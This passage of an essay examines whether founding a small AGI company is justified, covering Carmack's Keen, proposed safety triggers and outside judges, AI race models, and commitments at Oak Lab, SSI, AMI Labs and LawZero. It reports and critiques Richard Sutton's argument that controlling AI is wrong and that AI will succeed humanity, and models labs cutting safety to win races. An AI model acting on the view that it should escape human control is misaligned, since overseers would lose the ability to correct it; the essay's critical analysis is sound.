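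So the evidence from language models is a poor guide to when an unconventional design will start to work, but a better guide to how quickly it might improve after that. It doesn't undermine Carmack's uncertainty about the form AGI will take, and a founder may reasonably doubt that language models will lead to it. The weakest part of the case for waiting seems to be the claim that there will be enough time for safety work later.

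### Who decides that the toddler has arrived

Someone could argue that the trigger has already been met. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar game-like environments, work out the goal without instructions and plan how to reach it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which is well beyond most toddlers. Carmack could reply that the model doesn't keep learning afterwards and has no desire to play. What he said in 2022 is vague enough to support either reading.

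The loose definition of AGI also helps people who want to announce it early. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. As AGI Society points out, neither gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Nvidia sells AI chips and OpenAI sells AI models, so both men have a financial incentive to say that AGI is here. A founder who has promised to take safety seriously once AGI is near has the opposite incentive, to decide that it is still a long way off.

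A company can have a financial reason to postpone safety work even when the public would benefit from a pause. Suppose a pause to do this work would cost the company $1 million and prevent a disaster that would otherwise cost the public $1 billion. The pause is worthwhile for the public if the probability of the disaster without it exceeds 0.1%. But a company worth $20 million can't lose more than that, so it benefits financially from pausing only if the probability exceeds 5%.

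A decent founder will count other people's losses as well as their own. But the founder has to judge how likely harm is after spending years persuading investors and employees that the project will turn out well. Even an honest founder can therefore estimate the probability a little too low.

Anthropic's experience shows how this can happen even when a company has written down a number. Its safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI is speeding up its research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the report, the company put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"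 would have told readers more.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. After the November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather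 than what it had observed in current ones.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a threshold, letting outsiders see its private figures, and eventually declaring the threshold met. But outsiders could tell how close the August judgment had been only because METR had access to the private report. If a small company sets its own trigger and judges in private whether it has been met, outsiders can't tell how close the judgment was.

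### A written test, a date and an outside judge

Carmack's toddler standard could easily become a usable trigger for safety work. Patel suggests measuring how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, a test that would work for any kind of system, including language models and brain-like networks. A founder could, for example, define the trigger as one system learning six new games in twenty hours each, as well as an average four-year-old does, without anyone changing its code between games. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, similarly proposed ten difficult tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

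GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the test's standard software, and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. With a pass mark of 80%, a founder could pass or fail the same model by choosing the software. The founder's test should therefore specify the software as well as the task, and someone outside the company should keep the games secret so that nobody can train the system on them. Because dangerous skills can appear before a model passes this test, the founder also needs separate tests for abilities such as hacking.

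A review date guards against a badly chosen test. If AI takes an unexpected form, it could be dangerous without ever playing a video game like a four-year-old. A founder could promise to publish a fresh assessment every six months, and another whenever a training run uses ten times as much computation as any before it. Carmack's forecast had no review date. If he had agreed in 2022 to revisit it two years later, he would have had to explain in public whether GPT-4 and the new data centres had changed his mind, and why.

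The judge should have no shares in the company, and the founder should appoint them before there is a result to dispute. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about half a person-year. METR accepted no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. A team of twelve can't expect that much attention and doesn't need it. Two university researchers could probably run six games in a few weeks and publish a one-page result.

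The founder also has to say what the company will do if the test is passed, because starting discussions wouldn't by itself stop the next training run. A stronger commitment would be to start no larger run until the judge had reported on the safety work. Investors may object that a false alarm could ruin the company, and a crude test will sometimes produce one. The founder could keep the right to overrule the judge, as long as the company published its reasons before the run began.

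## Whether it is right to found a company to build AGI

A written test and an outside judge affect how a founder builds AGI, but the founder first has to decide whether to start the company at all. That decision brings duties that the dental engineer never had. She is responsible for how her agent works, but somebody else decided to sell it to clinics. A founder chooses the goal, persuades other people to spend years on it and takes money from investors who expect results. If the project succeeds, it may also endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

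### Keen's money

Carmack started working on AGI partly because OpenAI tried to hire him. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he recalls that Sam Altman invited him to a conference, where Altman and OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever tried to recruit him. Carmack knew only the basics of machine learning and was flattered. He didn't take the job, but he says the pitch "really planted the seed". He asked Sutskever for a reading list, worked through about 40 papers, and later founded a company with the same goal as OpenAI's.

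Carmack had planned to pay for the research himself, but in August 2022 he raised $20 million. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, led the round with the entrepreneur Daniel Gross, and the investors included Patrick Collison of Stripe, Tobi Lütke of Shopify and the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Carmack tweeted that he could have funded the work himself, but that other people's money gave him "a greater sense of discipline and determination" (Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022)). He left Meta that December. In September 2023, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, became his research partner, and the two aimed to have a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", according to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023).

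By his own account, Carmack was honest with his investors. He told them there was a "non-negligible chance" he would work out some important parts of the breakthrough, not that he was likely to make it. They could judge those odds for themselves and could lose no more than they put in. His "overactive sense of responsibility about other people's money" is a good quality in a founder who has investors.

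Feeling answerable to investors can also push a founder in the wrong direction, because investors in an AGI company want AGI, which gives the founder a reason to hurry. Employees have at least chosen the work and can leave, provided the founder has been honest with them about the dangers. The public has put in no money and may have the most to lose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many possible harms from AI affect third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A founder who felt strongly responsible for other people's lives would at least be as candid with the public as Carmack was with his investors, and would give them an estimate of the chance of disaster.

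### Risk without consent

Driving to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian will die, so nobody could drive if putting other people at risk always required their permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk credits Robert Nozick with stating the problem. He asked how small a chance of harming someone must be before imposing it no longer violates that person's rights. Any fixed cut-off looks arbitrary, since stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

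The entry suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations can override it. One person may expose another to a risk if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the other person's advantage. Driving passes this test reasonably well, because drivers endanger one another but each gets to drive in return.

AGI companies are much harder to justify as part of a fair exchange of risks. Hardly anyone can start one, so most people bear the risk without being able to impose a similar one. A founder may answer that everybody will share the benefits, such as better medicine. That would count in the founder's favour if some arrangement existed to ensure this. Insurance could compensate the victims of smaller accidents, but no compensation is possible for human extinction.

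In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Smith (2024) looks for a solution in the nature of risk rather than the nature of rights. Besides asking how probable a harm is, we can ask whether it would be a normal result of the action or would need special explanation. When a careful driver hits somebody, there is usually an explanation, such as a burst tyre, but no such explanation is needed when a driver with closed eyes does, even on a quiet road where the odds were low. A founder who builds a general system without knowing how to control what it pursues resembles the driver with closed eyes, however unlikely the company is to succeed.

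Some critics think AGI companies should have asked the public first. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for never doing so. It quotes a founder's old idea of letting people elect representatives to a governance board, because an outsider would otherwise wonder why "these fuckers get to decide what happens to me". Polls suggest many people would have had doubts. In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher.

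A poll about AI in general can't approve or forbid a particular company, and getting everyone's consent is impossible. Societies usually rely instead on a public authority that voters can replace. A nuclear power station, for example, needs a licence from a regulator but not the individual consent of everyone who lives nearby. Nobody needs such a licence to start a small AGI company, so the case for starting one depends on the founder's own arguments.

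### "Someone else will build it"

The most common of these is the replaceability argument:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not this founder tries.
2. So the founder's company doesn't change whether people face the dangers of AGI.
3. Founding a company isn't seriously wrong if it makes no difference to those dangers.
4. So it isn't seriously wrong to found this one.

Even if AGI is certain to arrive, a founder can affect when it arrives and how well prepared people are, so the second step doesn't follow from the first. Carmack called AGI "essentially inevitable" but immediately added that much of what he had been good at was "bringing something that might be inevitable forward in time". He thought 3D games would have appeared without him, only years later. His remark is a good answer to anyone who uses inevitability as an excuse, though he wasn't doing so himself. If one company makes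 AGI arrive two years sooner, everyone else has two fewer years to prepare.

The first premise may also be false, and people can make it true by acting on it. During the Second World War, American physicists built the atomic bomb partly because they feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb" (quoted in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*).

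*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for it. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it might as well try to win. Each of these firms could truthfully say that the others would carry on without it. But Parfit's point about the two programmers who each wrote a faulty rule applies here too, since nobody would be in danger if all the firms had acted differently.

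A defender can reply that one founder has no power over the others, and that refusing alone may achieve as little as Joseph Redmon's refusal did. This is often true, but it shows only that founding the company does little harm, and a founder who makes little difference also does little good. Carmack raised money on the ground that he might personally find something the big labs would miss. Founders who tell investors that only they can do the work can't consistently use this defense.

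### What happens when another team joins the race

The replaceability argument assumes that other companies would behave the same with or without the newcomer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which a newcomer changes how the others behave.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

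Each team faces a trade-off. If it drops a few precautions, it is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. When nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses

s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. Below that limit, doubling the number of teams halves the precautions that each one takes.

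Danger usually increases when teams know more about their own and their rivals' abilities. A team that learns it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a strong team that learns a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. The table below applies the model's formulas to one case, with e = 1 and µ = 2, so that differences in skill can count for up to twice as much as abandoning every precaution.

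| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In all three cases, the teams give up their precautions without changing anyone's position in the race. The most capable team still wins, as it would have if every team had chosen complete safety.

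Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it if skill matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

All of this depends on the strong assumptions that only the winner can cause a disaster, that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, and that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relaxed the last assumption by letting luck play a part in a model of two states racing for a military technology. They found that the race is more dangerous when both sides' capabilities are public than when each side knows only its own, but only if a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Otherwise, openness makes the race safer on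 balance, because states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less.

For a small startup, the model's most doubtful assumption is that all teams draw their capability from the same range. This makes a newcomer as likely to win as anyone else, which Keen was not. The model therefore probably exaggerates how much a company of that size would alarm OpenAI just by opening, and is more relevant once the company demonstrates something. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought that because nobody knew how hard AI was, real AI researchers were close to the safest case, in which nobody knows anyone's capability. Every lab would learn from a convincing demonstration that the goal was near and who was closest.

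### A careful founder

Some founders accept that AGI is dangerous and give that as their reason for building it. They argue that if somebody has to be first, it should be somebody careful, and that they would be more careful than the companies now leading.

Most founders probably believe they would be more careful than their rivals, so the belief is weak evidence that they would be. Competition also makes careful founders less careful. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who always develops safely earns 59 points against another safe player but only 5.4 against an unsafe one. The unsafe player earns 121.6 if no disaster follows, so developing unsafely against a safe rival gives a higher expected score unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 51.5%. According to the paper's title, falling behind made players develop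 less safely, and a small AGI company starts out behind.

Suppose the founder stays careful anyway. The founder's company still affects the rest of the race, and a made-up example shows how much this matters. Assume that somebody will build AGI in any case and that only the first system can cause a disaster. The existing companies would run a 15% risk of one. The founder would run a 10% risk and has a 1% chance of being first. If the new company changes nothing else, the total risk is

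0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 15% = 14.95%,

which is 0.05 percentage points lower than if the founder had stayed out. Now suppose the rivals hurry slightly because of the new company, and their risk rises to 15.1%. The total becomes

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 15.1% ≈ 15.05%,

or about 0.05 points higher than if the founder had stayed out.

More generally, let p be the founder's chance of being first, f the founder's risk, r the rivals' risk and d the amount by which the founder's entry raises it. Entry makes the world safer only if

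d < p(r − f)/(1 − p).

With the numbers above, d must be less than about 0.05 points. Even if the founder could guarantee perfect safety, the limit would be only 0.15 points. The limits are this low because the founder's own care matters only in the 1% of cases where the founder wins, and the effect on rivals matters in the other 99%.

Founders rarely estimate that effect. Carmack gave Dallas Innovates a 95% chance of clear signs of AGI by 2050 and a "couple percent" for his own success, but no figure for how Keen might change what other companies did. A quiet company with $20 million probably didn't make OpenAI hurry much. But 0.05 points isn't much either, so a founder can't assume that the effect is too small to count. A founder can investigate some of it by checking whether rivals raised their spending or moved a release forward after earlier startups announced results, and by asking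 what the people the company wants to hire would otherwise be doing. Keen was founded partly because of another company's recruiting.

A founder's effect on rivals can also be good. If a careful founder's example lowered the rivals' risk by 0.1 points, total risk would fall by about 0.15 points, three times the benefit of entering without influencing anyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly commits to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too.

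*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivals respond to a small act of restraint by one lab. With three labs, the rivals slow down only if winning is worth more than three times what a lab would be worth without winning. With four labs, it must be worth more than eight times as much. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up. In this model, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all the labs.

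A founder could also try to make rivals safer by giving them better safety methods, which a company can do without building AGI. Some of the benefit would be lost, because labs would respond to better protection by going faster. In Gan's model, when labs learn about safety 25% faster, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if they kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%, which is still a large improvement.

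### A company that will probably fail

One view is that a company like Keen is too unlikely to build AGI to be worth worrying about. Most startups fail, and a company that never builds AGI can't lose control of it. Carmack himself said of the $20 million, "It might pan out, it probably won't."

A small chance of success counts towards the harms as well as the benefits. Carmack, appealing half-jokingly to Pascal's Mugging, reasoned that a couple of percent chance of something worth trillions was "not a bad bet". Two percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, a thousand times what his investors put in. By the same arithmetic, the founder in the example above has a 1% chance of being first and a 10% chance of disaster after that, so a one in a thousand chance of personally causing a disaster. If it killed everyone, that would be about eight million expected deaths. Rivals might have caused the same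 disaster, so the net effect could be far smaller, but the founder has to argue this and can't rely on the low odds alone.

Carmack also said he could take the bet "because I'm not worried about ruin". He meant his own finances, and he was right about those, but his wealth doesn't protect other people from ruin.

A company can fail commercially and still contribute to somebody else's AGI. Carmack said he might find "two super-clever things" and then team up with another company or sell Keen to one. His ideas could then have their greatest effect at a lab whose safety practices he had no say in. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous the more the eventual loser's precautions affect the risk, so the danger depends partly on whether losing teams are also handling dangerous systems.

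A better version of the defence applies to firms that stay well behind the leader. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so a firm well behind adds nothing to it directly. A small team that runs modest experiments, keeps its ideas secure and doesn't provoke its rivals probably does very little harm.

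That description fits Keen's early plan, which was to spend several years on small experiments and use its money slowly. But the company then planned to "throw some scale at it" if the results looked good. The defence therefore gets weaker as the company does better, and almost none of it is left by the time the company is ready to train a large system. A founder who relies on this defence at the start should expect to justify the project again, with better arguments, before scaling up.

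### Benefits large enough to justify the risk

Carmack expects enormous value from AGI. He imagines companies hiring "universal remote employees" over the internet. He argues that a world of eight billion people is far better than one in which 50 million lived in caves, and that artificial workers would speed up progress as population growth did.

Decker argues more starkly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone now alive is going to die, and that developing AGI is the only plausible way to prevent it. Decker concludes that people should worry less than they do about the chance that AGI will kill them.

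This argument depends on the very large assumption that AGI could abolish death. It also depends on a comparison between building AGI and never building it, but founders more often face a choice between building it sooner and building it more safely. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If Decker's assumption is right, a year's delay would mean that those people die when AGI could have saved them. The delay would still save more of the people now alive than would die because of it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

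Gan's model illustrates how much delay might reduce the risk. In it, three racing labs go from automated programming to AI better than any human scientist in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule designed to maximise the labs' own joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance is 6%. On Decker's assumption, the extra 51 months would mean about 255 million more deaths. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the lower risk would save about 5.5 billion lives in expectation. Gan took the 75% from an AI Futures Project scenario rather than estimating it, so these figures are only illustrative. But the delay would still be worthwhile even if the model overstated the reduction in risk tenfold.

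Decker concedes that "some amount of safety is good", and someone who accepts these sums could still support building AGI eventually. Another problem is that such sums leave out who bears the risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between a 90% chance of killing one person and a 1% chance of killing each of a hundred people. The first option causes fewer expected deaths, but many people would think it unfair to put nearly all the danger on one person.

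Large benefits are a good reason to ask the public to accept a risk, and they make the public more likely to agree, but they don't give a founder the authority to accept it on everyone's behalf. In the same way, a doctor can't operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably help. People also differ in their reasons to gamble on AGI. A healthy young parent's reasons, for example, are very different from an elderly billionaire's.

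### Many small efforts

The last defence is the political argument that if a few companies control AGI, they will have dangerous power over everyone else, so more independent efforts should make the world safer. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but worries that in the name of safety "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier".

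How concentrated the AI industry is depends on what one counts. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, found that usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, was spread across a dozen suppliers, the largest with 19% of usage. People use OpenRouter to switch between models, so it probably makes the market look more open than it is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted business relationships between companies from December 2022 to June 2026 and found that concentration was rising even as the number of companies grew, so new startups alone don't seem to be reversing the trend.

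Carmack's own argument for independence was that he saw "groupthink" among the big labs, which hire from the same pool of researchers, and wanted to be one of the "random test points" elsewhere. This has some support from economics. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a race to release AI too early is more likely when companies' technologies resemble one another. A startup with a different method might make the industry a little less uniform. It might also find a safer design, although Carmack was looking for a more capable one.

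The race models count against the political version of the defence. In Gan's main calculations, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Each of those labs has a large supply of computing power, so a twelve-person company wouldn't count as one until it grew. More companies also make agreements harder. Gan notes that in September 2026 Nvidia and five leading AI developers accepted a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. If they did agree on a limit, every capable company outside the agreement would give them a reason to break it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress.

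Defenders can rightly reply that a cartel of five companies is also dangerous and that the race models mostly leave this danger out, so the number of companies can't be the only consideration. But power can be spread without starting more companies that each hope to win. If every lab in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In practice, publication is slower and less complete, and it would also help foreign rivals and people who want to misuse the results. Konwinski, who also rejects "openness at all costs", proposes a shared research commons with enough resources to compete. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could help in some circumstances.

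Founding a private AGI startup is an odd way to spread power. It will do little toward that aim if it fails, and if it succeeds, the technology will be controlled by a dozen people and their investors, with fewer colleagues to object to their decisions than the head of a large lab has.

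## What founders of small AGI companies have committed to

The founder of a small AGI company can give up some control before there is much to argue over. Small companies have made few commitments of this kind, and most are too vague to enforce.

### Seventy-two projects in 2020

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to list every AGI project in the world in 2017 and again in 2020. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), the second list, drew on company databases, code-sharing sites and academic papers. It includes 72 projects that had shown some activity in the previous three years. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and another 23 had up to about 15. Some seemed to be one person's hobby. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic projects in Switzerland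 that studied and simulated the brain.

The survey recorded a goal only if the project or its leaders had stated it explicitly. Thirty-eight projects named benefiting humanity as a goal, 26 named advancing knowledge and three named making money. Some named more than one. Since 45 of the projects belonged to for-profit companies, the count of three understates how many sought profit. A company that described AGI as a product to sell, without mentioning profit, did not count as seeking profit.

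Fitzgerald and her co-authors then sorted the projects by their attitude to safety. Eighteen were "active", meaning they had dedicated efforts to make AGI safe. Twelve were "moderate", meaning they acknowledged the dangers but had no such efforts. Four were "dismissive" and argued that the worries were mistaken. The other 38 had published too little to classify.

Neglect of safety was probably widespread, as the survey concludes, though a hobbyist's silence on a code-sharing site is weak evidence of neglect, and some projects may have worked on safety privately. Five of the 13 purely academic projects were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of the 42 purely corporate ones. That is a small difference for groups of this size, although the survey singles out academics for doing little.

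The survey's main weakness as a measure of commitments is that its categories describe attitudes. A project could count as active without having promised anything, and dismissing other people's concerns did not disqualify it.

### Five organisations in 2026

Of today's startups, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs would probably count as active under the survey's rules, because both describe safety as part of what they are building. Keen might count as moderate, since Carmack conceded to Fridman that the people who want to start early may be right. Richard Sutton's Oak Lab could well count as dismissive. The companies' commitments differ much less than these labels suggest. LawZero is a nonprofit that is not trying to build AGI in the same sense, but the table includes it because it has bound itself in a different way.

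| Organisation | Stated aim | Founder's view of the danger | Safety framework, outside testing or limit on release | Legal form, and who could enforce a promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen Technologies (Dallas, 2022) | AGI | John Carmack: safety work is premature until early signs of AGI appear | None found by December 2026 | Private company; its investors |
| Oak Lab (Toronto, 2026) | An agent that never stops learning and runs on about 20 watts | Richard Sutton: fear is a bad reason to control AI | None found by December 2026 | Private startup; its founders and any investors |
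| Safe Superintelligence (Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, 2024) | A safe superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever: the problem is how powerful AI will be | A plan to release nothing else first, now in doubt; no framework or outside testing found by December 2026 | Private American corporation; its investors |
| AMI Labs (Paris, 2025) | AI that understands the physical world and is "controllable and safe" | Yann LeCun: safety should come from the design | Guardrails as part of the design; no framework or outside testing found by December 2026 | French simplified company; its shareholders |
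| LawZero (Montreal, 2025) | AI that evaluates and oversees but pursues no goals of its own | Yoshua Bengio: AI could become as destructive as nuclear bombs | A design without goals; no framework or outside testing found by December 2026 | Nonprofit; its board and public authorities |

As of December 2026, there were no known independent assessments of safety practices at Keen, Oak Lab, Safe Superintelligence or AMI Labs. Evaluators such as METR concentrate on the companies with the most capable models. This is sensible, but it leaves outsiders with little information about these smaller companies beyond what their founders choose to publish.

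### Carmack's robot and Sutton's successors

Carmack described the work of his company, Keen Technologies, at a conference in Edmonton in 2025. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he had built a robot that watches a real Atari console through a camera and plays it with a mechanical joystick. He wanted to find out which learning methods still work when the environment keeps running while the program chooses its next move. A robot that plays Atari needs no safety framework, and Carmack has never claimed that Keen has one.

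Fourteen months later Keen lost its best-known researcher, Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. In July 2026 he announced that he and Khurram Javed had "broken away" to follow a slightly different path, Constantin reports. Their new company, Oak Lab, wants to build an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using about as much power as a human brain. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, Oak Lab's algorithms learn from each experience as it happens, without storing or replaying the data.

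The split shows that a founder's promises cover a company's computers and code much better than its ideas. If Keen had adopted strict rules in 2023, the rules would have bound the company, but Sutton and Javed could still have left with everything they had learned there.

Sutton is also unusual among founders in objecting to control of AI on principle. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he compares the politics of AI to the politics of people, and argues that in both we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and look for decentralised cooperation. He describes AI as the next big step in the development of the universe, to be met with courage and pride. In another talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and that they might eventually become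 our "successors".

He gave Patel a four-part argument in September 2025 that this succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide how the world should handle AI.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

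The first step is true today, but people have sometimes held back without a world government, as biologists did when they suspended recombinant DNA research in 1974. The second and third are plausible if research continues. The fourth is doubtful when applied to people, since the most intelligent person in a country seldom runs it, though a much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Even if all four steps are true, they show only that succession will happen, not whether it would be good. Sutton's answer to that second question depends on his claim that controlling such systems would be wrong.

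That claim deserves serious consideration, because an AI system with interests of its own could be harmed as well as cause harm. But Sutton's comparison with human politics isn't enough to support his position. Free societies still have courts, and they require pilots to pass tests before flying passengers, which nobody considers slavery. A developer could accept everything Sutton believes about the dignity of AI and still test a system before giving it access to a hospital.

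The danger hardly came up when Sutton and Javed explained their plans on the podcast of Sequoia Capital, a venture firm. In the episode, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a host asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right. Sutton replied, "I don't think that's true at all", and said he expected the world to become more interesting for people. The host agreed, and the conversation soon turned to hiring. Sutton also thinks AI may replace us as the leading species. The two views are consistent, since people might lead interesting lives in a world that AI mostly runs. But an investor who heard only the podcast wouldn't learn about the second view, which most people would want to know before helping to fund the work.

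One of Oak Lab's technical aims has more to do with safety than its founders' politics do. Sutton described the company's biggest ambition as a mind that keeps training itself and stays coherent, "rather than drifting off into crazy land". Any system that keeps learning while in use will need to stay coherent. But a coherent system can still have harmful aims, so somebody also has to check what its aims have become.

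### Safe Superintelligence's single product

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. In June 2024 he launched Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy from OpenAI and Daniel Gross, who had helped lead Keen's funding round (Hetzner, 2024). On its home page, *Superintelligence is within reach*, the company promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It calls this a "straight shot", meaning that it will not sell weaker systems along the way. It also promises to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety "always remains ahead".

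The single-product plan is the more specific of these promises, and it was meant to help with safety. A company with nothing to sell has no launch dates to meet and no customers to lose to a faster rival. The promise to keep safety ahead of capability is harder to assess, because the page doesn't explain how to measure the gap between them.

In November 2025, Patel asked Sutskever whether the company still planned a straight shot. "Maybe," he replied. He still liked being insulated from the market's "rat race", but said the plan might change because superintelligence might take a long time and because there was a lot of value in having the best AI "out there impacting the world".

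Later in the interview he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He thought that people, including most of those who build AI, find future AI hard to imagine, and that reading an essay about it can't replace seeing it work. He said this change of mind might affect his company's plans. Even under a straight shot, he had always imagined a gradual release, and the only question was what would come out first.

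Patel offered a different reason for releasing systems early. Aeroplanes and Linux became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. This is a good argument for releasing weaker AI systems early, because people can survive and study their failures, but it is less reassuring about the first very powerful system. Developers can also learn about that system from earlier ones only if they fail in similar ways.

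Sutskever compared the product to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but is eager to learn, and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Much of its ability would therefore develop after its release. A gradual release in his sense could mean giving a few people access to something that soon becomes extremely capable, rather than selling a series of modest chatbots.

His change of mind may well be an improvement. A laboratory that shows the world nothing until it has a superintelligence leaves everyone else no time to prepare, and he explained his reasons in public before acting on them. But his original promise to avoid commercial pressure did little to bind him. He could revise it in an interview, and it was hard to enforce because the people best placed to object were investors, who apply that pressure themselves and would probably be glad of a product.

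The pressure on Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has grown since. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to a long-term partnership that gives the company Nvidia's newest hardware (SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026)). A Chinese news report, 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026; roughly, "Ilya wins a big bet from Jensen Huang"), adds that SSI expected ten times as much computing power within a year, and that several newspapers put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. SSI had no revenue and still described a safe superintelligence as its only goal. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to reveal a product.

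Nvidia looked closely at the company's secret research before making the deal, according to 智东西, so at least one outsider has inspected it. But Nvidia was deciding whether to invest, and it sells the chips, so it has an interest in the research going ahead. Its inspection can't replace one by somebody free to publish bad news.

Sutskever told Patel that "the whole problem is the power" and that capping the power of the strongest superintelligence would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. He worried most about systems running on continent-sized computer clusters. His company could at least set a cap for itself, such as a limit on the computing power of any one system until outsiders have tested it, but he has not announced one.

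He also suggested building AI that cares about all sentient life, partly because the AI would be sentient too. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might give humans very little weight. Sutskever accepted that sentience might not be the best criterion. He and Sutton both extend moral concern to AI systems, and under either view it is unclear what would protect people if the systems' interests conflicted with theirs.

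### Safety by design at AMI Labs and LawZero

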